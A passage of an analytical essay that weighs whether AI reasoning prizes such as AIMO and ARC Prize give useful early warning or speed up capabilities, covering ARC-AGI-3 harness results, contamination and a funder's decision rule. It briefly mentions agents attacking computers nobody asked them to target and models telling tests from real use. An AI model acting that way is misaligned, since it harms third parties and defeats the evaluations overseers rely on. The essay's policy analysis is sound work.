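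Nvidia's team trained on solutions to 540,000 problems and developed GenSelect, a method for choosing between attempts. Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake more often than it finds the right answer. GenSelect shows the model several of its own solutions and trains it to pick the most promising one, so it can choose a good solution even if that solution appears only once. The team released its data as OpenMathReasoning, along with a series of models. Hugging Face then used OpenMathReasoning in training SmolLM3, so data from both AIMO winners has helped train the same family of open models.

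Nvidia has continued this line of work with a much larger model trained for olympiad proofs, which *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes. Nvidia released two versions of the model, along with the training data, 200 new olympiad-level problems and the proofs it submitted to the 2026 olympiad. It published the code in NeMo-Skills, the software collection its 2025 AIMO team was named after.

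The AIMO Prize can't be credited with all of this. Nvidia had published an earlier mathematics dataset, OpenMathInstruct, in February 2024, before the first AIMO contest opened. It also has a commercial reason to give away models and data, because it sells the graphics processors people need to use them. The prize may have influenced what the team worked on in 2025, but Nvidia would very likely have had a mathematics team without it.

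### OpenAI's models on AIMO problems

In March 2025, AIMO and OpenAI tested o3-preview, the model that had overtaken the ARC contest the previous December, on 50 unseen problems from the second AIMO contest. According to Nitarach, the model solved all 50 when given enough computing power, while the best Kaggle entry solved 34.

This gap of 16 problems reflects hardware as well as model quality. Contest entrants had five hours to attempt 50 problems on a small machine, and OpenAI did not have these limits. More computing power lets a system make more and longer attempts at each problem and compare the results. The comparison therefore shows what a frontier lab could achieve with a lot of computing power, but not how much better its model would have done on the contest machine.

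OpenAI announced o3-preview in December 2024, four months before Nvidia's team published its paper, so the model can't have depended on the published version of Nvidia's methods. OpenAI could have trained the model on NuminaMath, which had been public since July 2024. However, OpenAI was already working on reasoning models by that July, and a company with its resources can collect olympiad problems itself.

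A 2025 talk by the organisers, summarised in ICML's *AIMO Remarks* (2025), reported that open models were quickly catching up with commercial ones on mathematics where researchers agreed on how to measure progress, and that both had similar weaknesses on mathematics that lacked an agreed test. Open models had improved a great deal by the third contest, and one of the main reasons was that OpenAI had released an open model.

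On December 1, 2025, a post in the Zulip Chat Archive put the contest leaders at 38 out of 50 with open models, and its author called the results astounding. But Nitarach's entry averaged 39.3 over 21 runs using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with no further training, so the leaders may not have been adding much to OpenAI's model at that point.

#### What entrants could add to an open model

Nitarach tried to improve on this average and mostly failed. The program made eight attempts at each problem and took a vote, giving more weight to answers the model was confident about. Voting works best when attempts fail in different ways. If there are N attempts and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the vote is worth about

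N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6. Nitarach therefore told some attempts to start with small cases, others to work backwards, and others to identify the type of problem first.

The mixed strategies scored between 38 and 40, no real improvement on 39.3. The attempts were already varied enough, because wrong answers tended to differ from one another. None of Nitarach's 23 experiments reliably raised the average. Switching to OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered it by about eight points. An Nvidia model of roughly the same size as gpt-oss-120b scored only 23, although it had time for just three attempts per problem.

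Entrants still had some room to improve. Nitarach cites an analysis posted by the organisers, in which gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once to about 45 of the 50 final problems in 20 attempts, and to about 49 in 100 attempts. Recognising which attempt was right was harder. GenSelect was meant to solve this problem, and the teams near the top may have used something similar. If so, Nvidia's way of choosing answers may have been more useful to entrants in 2026 than its models were.

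#### A contest for fully open models

The AIMO Prize limited its June 2026 proof contest to base models from three families: OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, SmolLM from Hugging Face, and Apertus from a group of Swiss institutions. Their developers publish the training data and methods as well as the parameters. By contrast, OpenAI has released the parameters of gpt-oss-120b but not its training data.

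This rule makes spread much easier to measure. When a team improves gpt-oss-120b, nobody outside OpenAI can check how many similar problems the model had already seen. With a fully open model, researchers can search the training data for NuminaMath or OpenMathReasoning, train a new copy without them, and measure how much performance drops. This retraining is expensive for a large model but affordable for a small one. An entrant who does well under the rule also probably contributed more of the result, because fully open models started out weaker than the best downloadable ones.

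### Who gained

The largest gains that outsiders can verify have gone to academics and open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models' parameters. Both groups train on NuminaMath and OpenMathReasoning, and contest entrants reuse one another's programs within a year. Individuals have gained too. PR Newswire reports that the first AIMO contest was the first competition for 392 of its participants, 32 of whom finished in the top 100. Some may have gone on to work in AI, which would not show up in citations or dataset listings.

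The frontier labs have probably gained less, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their models often scored higher than the contest entries on mathematics and puzzles before the winners published. The labs also already had versions of the general methods, including voting over repeated attempts, writing code while reasoning, and refining programs. Test-time training on individual puzzles and the Tiny Recursive Model are better examples of methods that developed around ARC, and neither has an obvious use in a chatbot.

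However, the labs may have borrowed more than they have disclosed. NuminaMath is free to download, so at least one frontier lab has probably tried it. The important question is how much it improved the labs' models. A lab with its own supply of problems might have gained almost nothing, while a developer just starting on mathematics could have saved months of collecting and cleaning data.

This pattern helps smaller developers catch up more than it advances the frontier. That may reassure a funder worried mainly about the most capable models, but it is less reassuring for one worried about how many groups can build a strong reasoning model, because those groups need open datasets and cheap programs.

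## Testing for early warning: what the scores told outsiders, and when

Contest data can stay useful for years, but a warning loses its value once everyone knows about the capability. To count as early warning, a score must be accurate, become public before outsiders could have learned the same thing elsewhere, and reach someone who can act on it. The ARC scores from 2024 to 2026 are a good test case because several of them surprised experts.

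### OpenAI's o3 in December 2024

ARC Prize presented o3-preview's ARC-AGI-1 results with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the company's launch event on December 20, 2024, according to the foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet reported scores on the semi-private puzzles of 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

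Both scores were accurate for the system the foundation tested, but they were easy to misread. The larger setting was far too expensive for ordinary use, at an estimated cost of about $3,000 a puzzle, which ARC Prize later raised to about $30,000. The foundation also had no version of the model without OpenAI's training on public ARC puzzles, so it couldn't measure how much that training had helped. OpenAI's researchers described the puzzles as a tiny part of the training data, which is plausible, but outsiders couldn't check.

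The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different and weaker version. At medium effort it scored 53%, still the highest of any public model ARC Prize had tested. At high effort, many requests returned no answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that a smaller model, o4-mini, answered only 29 of the 100 puzzles at high effort and got 89% of those right. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 26% to 97%. ARC Prize asked people not to report the 89%, because the puzzles a model finishes first tend to be the easy ones.

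The December scores came nearly four months before the public could use o3, but they were no earlier than the other evidence. OpenAI chose the date and announced large gains in mathematics and programming at the same event. The foundation mainly added independent confirmation that the model could solve puzzles it had not seen.

Chollet, long sceptical of language models, wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". In 2025 he cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. So the result probably changed some forecasts, but it is much harder to find an official or a security team that made a different decision because of it.

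### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

The foundation designed its third test, a set of interactive games, to measure exploration and planning as well as reasoning. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a score based on how many actions a player needs compared with a person new to the game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them without penalty.

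For each level, the foundation divides the human's number of actions by the model's and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%, for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. Beating the human earns a small bonus, up to a limit. The final score is the average over all the games.

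Suppose one model completes the first level as efficiently as a person, takes twice as many actions on the second and third, and never finishes the fourth. It gets 100%, 25% and 25% for the levels it completed, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 15%.

A second model completes all five levels but takes three times as many actions as a person on each. It scores (1 ÷ 3)², or 11%, on every level and so 11% for the game. The first model has the higher score even though only the second won the game.

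The foundation also saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that could win every level at six times the human number would therefore score zero. The foundation considers this loss negligible, since those wins would have earned less than 3%. But the loss matters to someone who wants to know what a model could do if left running.

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The 100% means that people can solve every game, because the foundation had ten people try each one and kept it only if at least two finished. The average tester scored much lower, at 48%, according to OpenAI's estimate from the foundation's records of play.

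### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table lists the main ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 in order. "Hidden" covers the semi-private and fully private games. Only the contest winner's score comes from the fully private ones.

| Date | System | Games | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hidden | Official | 0.50% |
| March 25 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Public | Outside harness | 36.08% |
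| June 30 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Hidden | Official | 1.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden | Official | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Public | Outside harness | 98.98% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Hidden | Official | 30.16% |
| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
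| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hidden | Standard harness | 70.3% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hidden | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| December 4 | Tufa Labs, contest winner | Hidden | Offline program | 72.56% |

In March the foundation gave each model no tools and a short prompt telling it to win the game and reply with its next action. Within a day of the launch, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the company's harness had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from about 0.2% to 36.08% on the public games. The run cost $1,005, compared with $8,900 for the model on its own.

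Other groups soon did better. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where anyone can post results, lists scores of 63.1% in May and 78.4% on July 1. The official record barely moved in that time and was still 1.5% on June 30, according to Karten's *Continual Harness*.

In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described a harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its next moves. The harness scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues did not retrain any of the models, but they used a stronger model or a higher setting to rerun the games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the totals.

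OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% and looked at how it was playing. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's two settings corrected both problems, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced a sixth as much text.

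Chollet accepted OpenAI's argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He was content for companies to use their own general-purpose settings if they reported them and the cost. But the headline's comparison was unsound, because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games while the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came from the hidden ones.

The foundation now reports two scores. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter also allows memory features like OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's best scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also wrote down each game's rules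 in its own compact shorthand, which is close to what Zeng and colleagues had needed a harness to get from earlier models.

The choice of test setup can change which company appears to be ahead. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness in the autumn with 81.2%, compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

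### Why a low official score can reassure falsely

The record rose from 1.5% on June 30 to 99.9% sixty-four days later. An official who checked it on June 30 to see how well AI could cope with unfamiliar interactive systems would naturally have concluded that it could hardly cope at all.

The missing memory settings explain only part of this jump. Adding them multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by 2.9. The same gain on the hidden games would have raised its score from 7.8% to about 22%, still far below GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have been a much better model, and no change to the harness in July would have shown the official how good it would be.

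Other evidence at the time also gave reason to doubt the low scores. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed *Pokémon FireRed*. It had also beaten a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. When a model can win a new commercial game but gets stuck on the second level of a simple grid game, the test setup is probably at fault.

The outside harness scores were a better guide to what later models could do, and this may not have been luck. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the foundation predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, and gave step-by-step reasoning as an earlier example. Researchers first got it from models through prompting, and OpenAI later trained it into o1. If this pattern is common, the current model's performance with a good harness roughly forecasts what the next model will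 do unaided. Two examples are limited evidence, but the forecast takes little work to make.

The foundation reasonably kept harnesses out of its official scores, because a specialised harness contains a lot of its designers' intelligence and the foundation wants to measure the model's. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The score with the best available harness is more useful to a security team, because attackers are free to add whatever human ingenuity they have.

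### Why a high score on public games can mislead

The foundation keeps 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games, which it deliberately made different from the 25 public ones. Anyone can study the public games for weeks before running a model on them. To show that a perfect score on the public games might mean little, the foundation released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that in August an agent based on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals on how to play them. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 96.42% after learning from the manuals. This was good evidence that models can teach one another, but someone who saw only the score would have badly overestimated Gemini's ability to work out an unfamiliar game by itself.

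Contest entrants had the same problem. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who came third in the June milestone round, told ARC Prize that testing a program on the public games did not reliably predict its place on the leaderboard.

It isn't clear whether the public or the hidden games are harder. The technical paper describes the public games as materially easier, which fits GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the hidden ones. But in its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects models to score lower on them. It treats the two scores as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other. Outsiders therefore can't reliably estimate a hidden score from a public one.

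This left readers in July with two poor estimates: 7.8% from a harness that made the model lose earlier information, and about 99% on games that the harness designers could study. Running the best outside harnesses on the semi-private games would have been much more informative. The foundation's policy allows it to verify exceptional open-source entries this way, and it reimburses up to $2,500 of the cost.

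### Models that had practised on ARC puzzles

A poor harness makes a model look weaker than it is, and practice on similar problems can make it look more capable. Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code unprompted, which is the best-known sign of such practice. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how this practice could happen without a leak.

A company can have its model invent puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them. Software checks the answers, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model has practised on puzzles similar to almost any the test could contain. A hidden test set gives little protection if its puzzles resemble the public ones. The foundation believes something like this happened with both of its grid tests.

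The games are harder to practise for because only 25 are public and the hidden ones differ from them. A company could still generate thousands of similar games, and the foundation would have no direct way of knowing.

The semi-private problems could also leak, because companies receive them during testing. The foundation requires companies to agree not to keep the problems, and it tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. If the gap narrows, the problems may have leaked. This check becomes useless when both scores are close to 100%, because the gap is then small whether or not there was a leak.

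Contamination matters for early warning mostly because it can cause false alarms. ARC-AGI-2 does not seem to have caused one, since the models that did well on it were also improving quickly at mathematics and programming. An official who saw only the ARC-AGI-2 scores could not have ruled out a false alarm.

### Forecasts of olympiad gold

Forecasts of when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad show how much warning people had of another advance in reasoning. In early 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 at 8% and at least 16%, respectively. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that year, forecasters with strong track records put it at 2.3% on average and AI specialists at 8.6%.

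In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of the 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's time limits. Specialists had come closer to predicting this than professional forecasters had, but almost everyone had thought it unlikely.

People who updated their forecasts had a year's notice. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. This result met all three conditions reasonably well. Mathematicians experienced in marking the olympiad graded the answers, the problems were new, and the date left time to prepare. The AIMO Prize was already running, but Google DeepMind did not enter it, so the prize money had little to do with the warning.

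The last public test before the 2025 announcements made AI look less capable than it was. MathArena, a group that tests models on newly published competition problems, ran the leading public models on that year's olympiad within days of the contest. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, when a bronze medal needed 19. OpenAI announced its gold-level result almost immediately afterwards. MathArena's scores were accurate for the models it could use, but the companies had better, unreleased ones.

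### Whether a warning needs prize money

A test called First Proof offered no prize. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research, along with encrypted answers that they promised to unlock about a week later. Nobody could have found the solutions online. When the organisers tried the questions on public models beforehand, they got two correct answers.

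The companies did better with systems that were not generally available. OpenAI initially thought six of its proofs were probably right, then withdrew one after experts examined them. Most of the experts who checked the work of Google DeepMind's system judged that it had solved six problems, though they were not unanimous about one. The scores took time to settle, but within weeks outsiders knew that unreleased models could prove some of the smaller results that professional mathematicians need.

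First Proof was also early. Nine months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Few people would have predicted that from five or six short proofs, but the February results were a good reason to take AI research in mathematics seriously. The companies took part for the prestige.

They submit models to ARC for the same reason. Testing the models costs much less than a large prize. The two best Astra runs together cost about $45,000 at list prices, about a fifteenth of the $700,000 that the foundation reserved for a perfect score in the games contest. Both runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in the foundation's own testing policy. If the foundation had enforced that limit, the public would have waited longer for the year's most important ARC-AGI-3 result.

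Prize money also can't get the companies' scores published sooner. If the foundation tests a model before its release, the policy allows it to publish the results as late as 30 days afterwards. Results often come out within a day or so, but that is still too late for anyone who needed to prepare before the model was available. Publishing earlier would require the company's agreement, and a contest prize gives companies no reason to agree because they don't enter their commercial models.

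The best early harness results also did not depend on the contest. Symbolica and Zeng et al. used commercial models that the contest bans, and posted their results for publicity or out of interest.

The contest revealed that systems people can run on their own machines could play unfamiliar games far better than the official tests had suggested. In October, ARC Prize listed two open-weight models, Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56% on hidden games, using a program that had to run offline. The program's June version gave a small downloadable model from Alibaba the tools to write and run code as it played.

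By the time the foundation announced the contest results in December, several commercial models had scored above 97%, so the results gave no early warning about frontier models. They did show that much of the same ability was now available outside the companies' control. The prize money probably helped, since few people would fit a game-playing program onto a small offline machine without a reward. But entrants also needed the hidden games and a trusted scorer, and the foundation could have provided both with a much smaller prize.

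## Weighing early warning against speed-up

A contest like the ARC Prize probably speeds up frontier AI only slightly, perhaps by an hour, and its early warnings have been uneven. Whether the warnings justify the speed-up depends partly on one's view of how AI risk works, and people who care about safety disagree about that.

### The case for publishing what models can do

In 2023 Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center then housed the evaluation team that became METR, argued that sharing information about language models' abilities lowers risk even if it attracts investment. This information included test problems, results for particular systems and descriptions of what those systems do well and badly. He was also willing to publish small design improvements that were hard to separate from the results.

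His main worry was that people would underestimate what models can do. A company that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly assumes that its model can't tell a test from real use. He thought officials would respond mostly to evidence of capabilities unless a major accident came first. He guessed that better public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. In what he called a wild guess, he put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

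Christiano thought a published score would do little to speed up AI, because the people advancing it fastest learn the least from one. They use the models every day, and shortages of computing power and trained staff were already holding them back, so more enthusiasm would make little difference. Officials know much less and can learn more from the same score. This argument is more convincing now than it would have been in 2012, when the ImageNet result was news even to technology companies.

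One critic worried that labs would compete for the best score on a safety evaluation, and suggested publishing only the top result on each task without naming the model. Christiano's colleagues were already doing something similar by reporting how many systems had completed each task. A contest can't easily do this, because it has to announce a winner.

A bigger problem with using Christiano's argument to defend prizes is that he defended measuring systems that people had built or soon would build, whereas a prize pays people to build better ones. He said he would hesitate to speed up AI agents deliberately for the sake of safety, and considered it an inefficient way to help. His argument therefore supports paying for a test much more than it supports adding prize money.

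### Whether delay stores up progress

Christiano also argued that some acceleration now slows progress later. If companies spend billions on training models while almost nobody works on the software around them, the models could do much more than anyone has got them to do, and a small investment could release the improvement all at once. Doing that work early uses up the easy gains, so outsiders see a series of small improvements instead of a sudden jump.

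He guessed that one day of acceleration from better agents would give back half a day later, and thought anything from zero to 0.9 of a day was reasonable. He also guessed that a later day would be worth about twice as much, because researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones and governments would be paying more attention. The net cost of accelerating by a day, counted in present days, is then

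1 − (share given back × value of a later day) = 1 − (0.5 × 2) = 0.

If nothing comes back, the cost is the full day. If 0.9 comes back, acceleration is a gain of 0.8 days.

OpenAI tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, which is a good example of stored-up progress because the model already had the ability. But OpenAI found those settings itself, while contest entrants were fitting other models onto small offline machines, so a prize won't necessarily use up the stored-up gains that matter most.

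The argument is also weaker than it was in 2023, because reasoning and agents are no longer neglected. Christiano noted that the time given back must average zero across all kinds of progress, since moving everything forward by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. Only progress in neglected areas gives time back.

The more valuable later days may also have arrived already. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, compared slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a prize that speeds up AI today uses up the time Christiano hoped to save. If each day of acceleration gives back 0.2 of a later day, and a later day is worth 1.2 present days, the net loss is 0.76 present days.

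### The case for withholding

The opposing view starts from differential development, the principle that society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Read strictly, the principle means that safety funders should never pay for anything that adds any attention, talent or methods to capabilities work.

Supporters of this rule distrust estimates like "about an hour". Anyone can call their own contribution small, and people who enjoy building AI or own shares in AI companies have a reason to believe it. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all cited safety as a motive, and their companies now lead AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Projects that only measure AI can be compromised too.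 Critics said this had happened to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for.

The one-hour estimate counts only the work entrants do during a contest, so it leaves out the people a contest draws into frontier research. Suppose a contest draws in five people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, and 10,000 people already do that research. That is 0.05% more people. If progress speeds up by half the percentage that effort grows, the recruits advance progress by about 2.2 hours for every year they stay, compared with one hour from the entrants' contest work.

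The attention a prize attracts could speed up capabilities even more. If a surprising score led investors to add $100 million to a field spending $10 billion a year, the extra money would bring progress forward by 1.8 days. Even a 10% chance of this would mean an expected speed-up of 4.4 hours. That chance seems much lower in 2026, because investors can look at the companies' sales and have little need for a puzzle score.

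Withholding evidence also has drawbacks, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. Anthropic gave METR's researchers unusual access so they could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had left out. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of material they can't see. They also can't tell how much Anthropic was motivated by safety rather than by protecting its lead.

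Taken literally, the rule against contributing even slightly to capabilities would forbid much safety research, which also trains people and often makes models more useful. The rule works better as a burden of proof on funders who want to sponsor a reasoning prize. They should be able to say what early warning the prize will provide, and should ask someone with no stake in the contest to estimate how much it will speed up capabilities.

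### Chollet and Knoop want to accelerate AI

François Chollet and Mike Knoop object to secrecy for a different reason. In a 2024 interview, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He argued that its success had persuaded the leading labs to stop publishing and had drawn almost everyone into work on large language models. He thought these models relied on being prepared for everything in advance and handled anything new poorly. If the field lacked an important idea, a public contest would let many more people look for it, and open publication would let them build on one another's work.

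The closed labs have since done well on all three of Chollet's own tests, which makes a setback of that size hard to believe. He could fairly reply that they did so by switching to reasoning models, but the labs made that switch themselves while still keeping most of their research secret.

If Chollet was right that one missing idea stands between today's computers and AGI, a safety funder should be more worried, because publishing that idea could set off a very sudden advance on existing hardware. A believer in the storing-up argument might answer that it is best to find such an idea early, while there are fewer computers to run it on. That reply would have been stronger ten years ago, when there was much less hardware.

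One of the contest's stated goals is to accelerate AGI, and in its review of the 2025 results ARC Prize hoped to remain a "North Star" for the people who will eventually build it. Knoop, who wrote the review, added that the most useful benchmarks come from teams that want to drive progress. This is partly right, because finding the weaknesses of current models takes years of close study. But METR, whose purpose is to assess risk, also runs demanding tests, so a team doesn't have to want to accelerate AI to produce useful benchmarks.

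Funders can still work with people whose aims differ from theirs, but they should expect disagreement when those aims conflict. This could happen with ARC Prize, whose main purpose is to get methods published, if a winning method turned out to be dangerous to publish.

### The view that prizes no longer matter

A $2 million prize is 0.02% of a $10 billion research budget. Some people think this settles the debate, because a prize this small can neither speed up the field nor give it any new information.

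They are probably right about the entrants' work, but a larger prize doesn't make a warning more useful. Outsiders learned something new about AI in mathematics from First Proof, which offered no prize. Other people also now do much of this measuring, so a contest score has to add something to what they publish. METR publishes regular tests of public models, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its research AI performs and how well the company oversees its agents.

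If prizes hardly matter, a safety funder also has little reason to pay for one, since the same $2 million could support evaluators or security research. A prize has to do more good than harm, and more good than those other uses of the money.

### A decision rule

A funder can put these disagreements into one comparison. The prize is worth considering if

chance the score is news × chance someone acts on it × value of acting earlier

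is greater than

time saved × cost of a day's acceleration.

"Time saved" is the speed-up, as before. "Acts" means that someone slows down, tightens security or otherwise usefully prepares. If a company responds to a score by investing more, that counts as a harm. For prize money, the chance of news should include only what the money adds. If the test alone has a 40% chance of producing news and a contest raises it to 60%, the chance to use is 20%.

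The value of acting earlier is the hardest to express. One way is to ask how many days of slower frontier progress would be equally good. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much various measures would delay AI that can fully automate AI research. Postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays such AI by only two or three days. If a developer waits 14 days before using each new model for AI research, and keeps doing so throughout the period of rapid progress, the delay is about two weeks. With waits of 60 to 90 days, it is about two months. These are medians from very wide distributions.

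A score would more often hasten such a decision than cause it, so the table uses 5 and 10 days. In both columns, each day of acceleration counts as a full day lost. The unfavourable column adds about two hours for recruits.

| Input | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance the score is news | 20% | 10% |
| Chance someone acts on it | 10% | 1% |
| Value of acting earlier | 10 days | 5 days |
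| **Expected benefit** | **4.8 hours** | **7 minutes** |
| Time saved | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Cost of a day's acceleration | 1 day | 1 day |
| **Expected cost** | **1 hour** | **3 hours** |

When the numbers in the favourable column are changed one at a time, the chance that someone acts matters most. Halving either the chance of news or the value of acting leaves a benefit of 2.4 hours, still above the cost. If the time saved rises to three hours, the benefit of 4.8 hours still exceeds it. But if the chance that someone acts falls to 1%, the benefit drops to 29 minutes, which is less than the cost. To break even, that chance must be about 2% with the other favourable numbers and 25% with the unfavourable ones.

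This result depends partly on the input ranges, because the chance of action varies tenfold between the columns while the other inputs vary threefold at most. The highest estimate of time saved, about 13 hours, would also make the prize not worth funding. But someone who accepts Christiano's original numbers would set the harm from acceleration at zero, so any chance of a useful warning would justify the prize. A tenfold range for the chance of action still seems fair, because few officials or security teams are known to have changed a decision after reading a reasoning score.

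### Would anyone act on a score in 2026?

People in the industry are much more willing to discuss slowing down than they were a year ago. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories also said that the world lacks those tools, so an official who read an alarming score that month would have had few ways to respond.

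Governments have not moved far since. Garekar (2026) reported in September, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, that President Trump had rejected calls to slow down, and judged major safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. Two weeks later, six companies signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Members of the newly elected Congress want to regulate AI, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill has to survive a presidential veto.

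Companies are a better prospect because they can act without waiting for Congress. In November Amodei proposed making the 60-to-90-day wait a legal requirement, and Anthropic will try 14 days in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days inadequate almost beyond words. The wait is short, but because Anthropic's promise applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", someone has to measure whether a model does.

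OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further and suggested common limits that labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a good test of reasoning could usefully supplement it.

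*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had already proposed tying action to test results. A developer whose model failed a set of safety evaluations would pause some of its work, and other developers, once notified, would pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Under such a scheme, the chance that someone acts on a score could be far above 10%, because the developers would have agreed on the response beforehand.

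Reasoning contests have no such agreement behind them. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: how quickly AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither was a public test score. Puzzle scores compete with evidence like that for the attention of the same people.

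It may also be harder to produce scores that those people can learn from. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. A new test that could still measure them would have a good chance of providing new information, which another set of grid puzzles probably would not.

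The calls to pace AI therefore justify a figure near 10% only if a company or agency has a decision to make and has said how a score would affect it. Before spending anything, a funder can ask a few companies and agencies what they would do differently at a given score. If none of them has an answer, 1% is more realistic, and the prize money fails the test even with the other favourable numbers.

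## Choosing what the prize pays for

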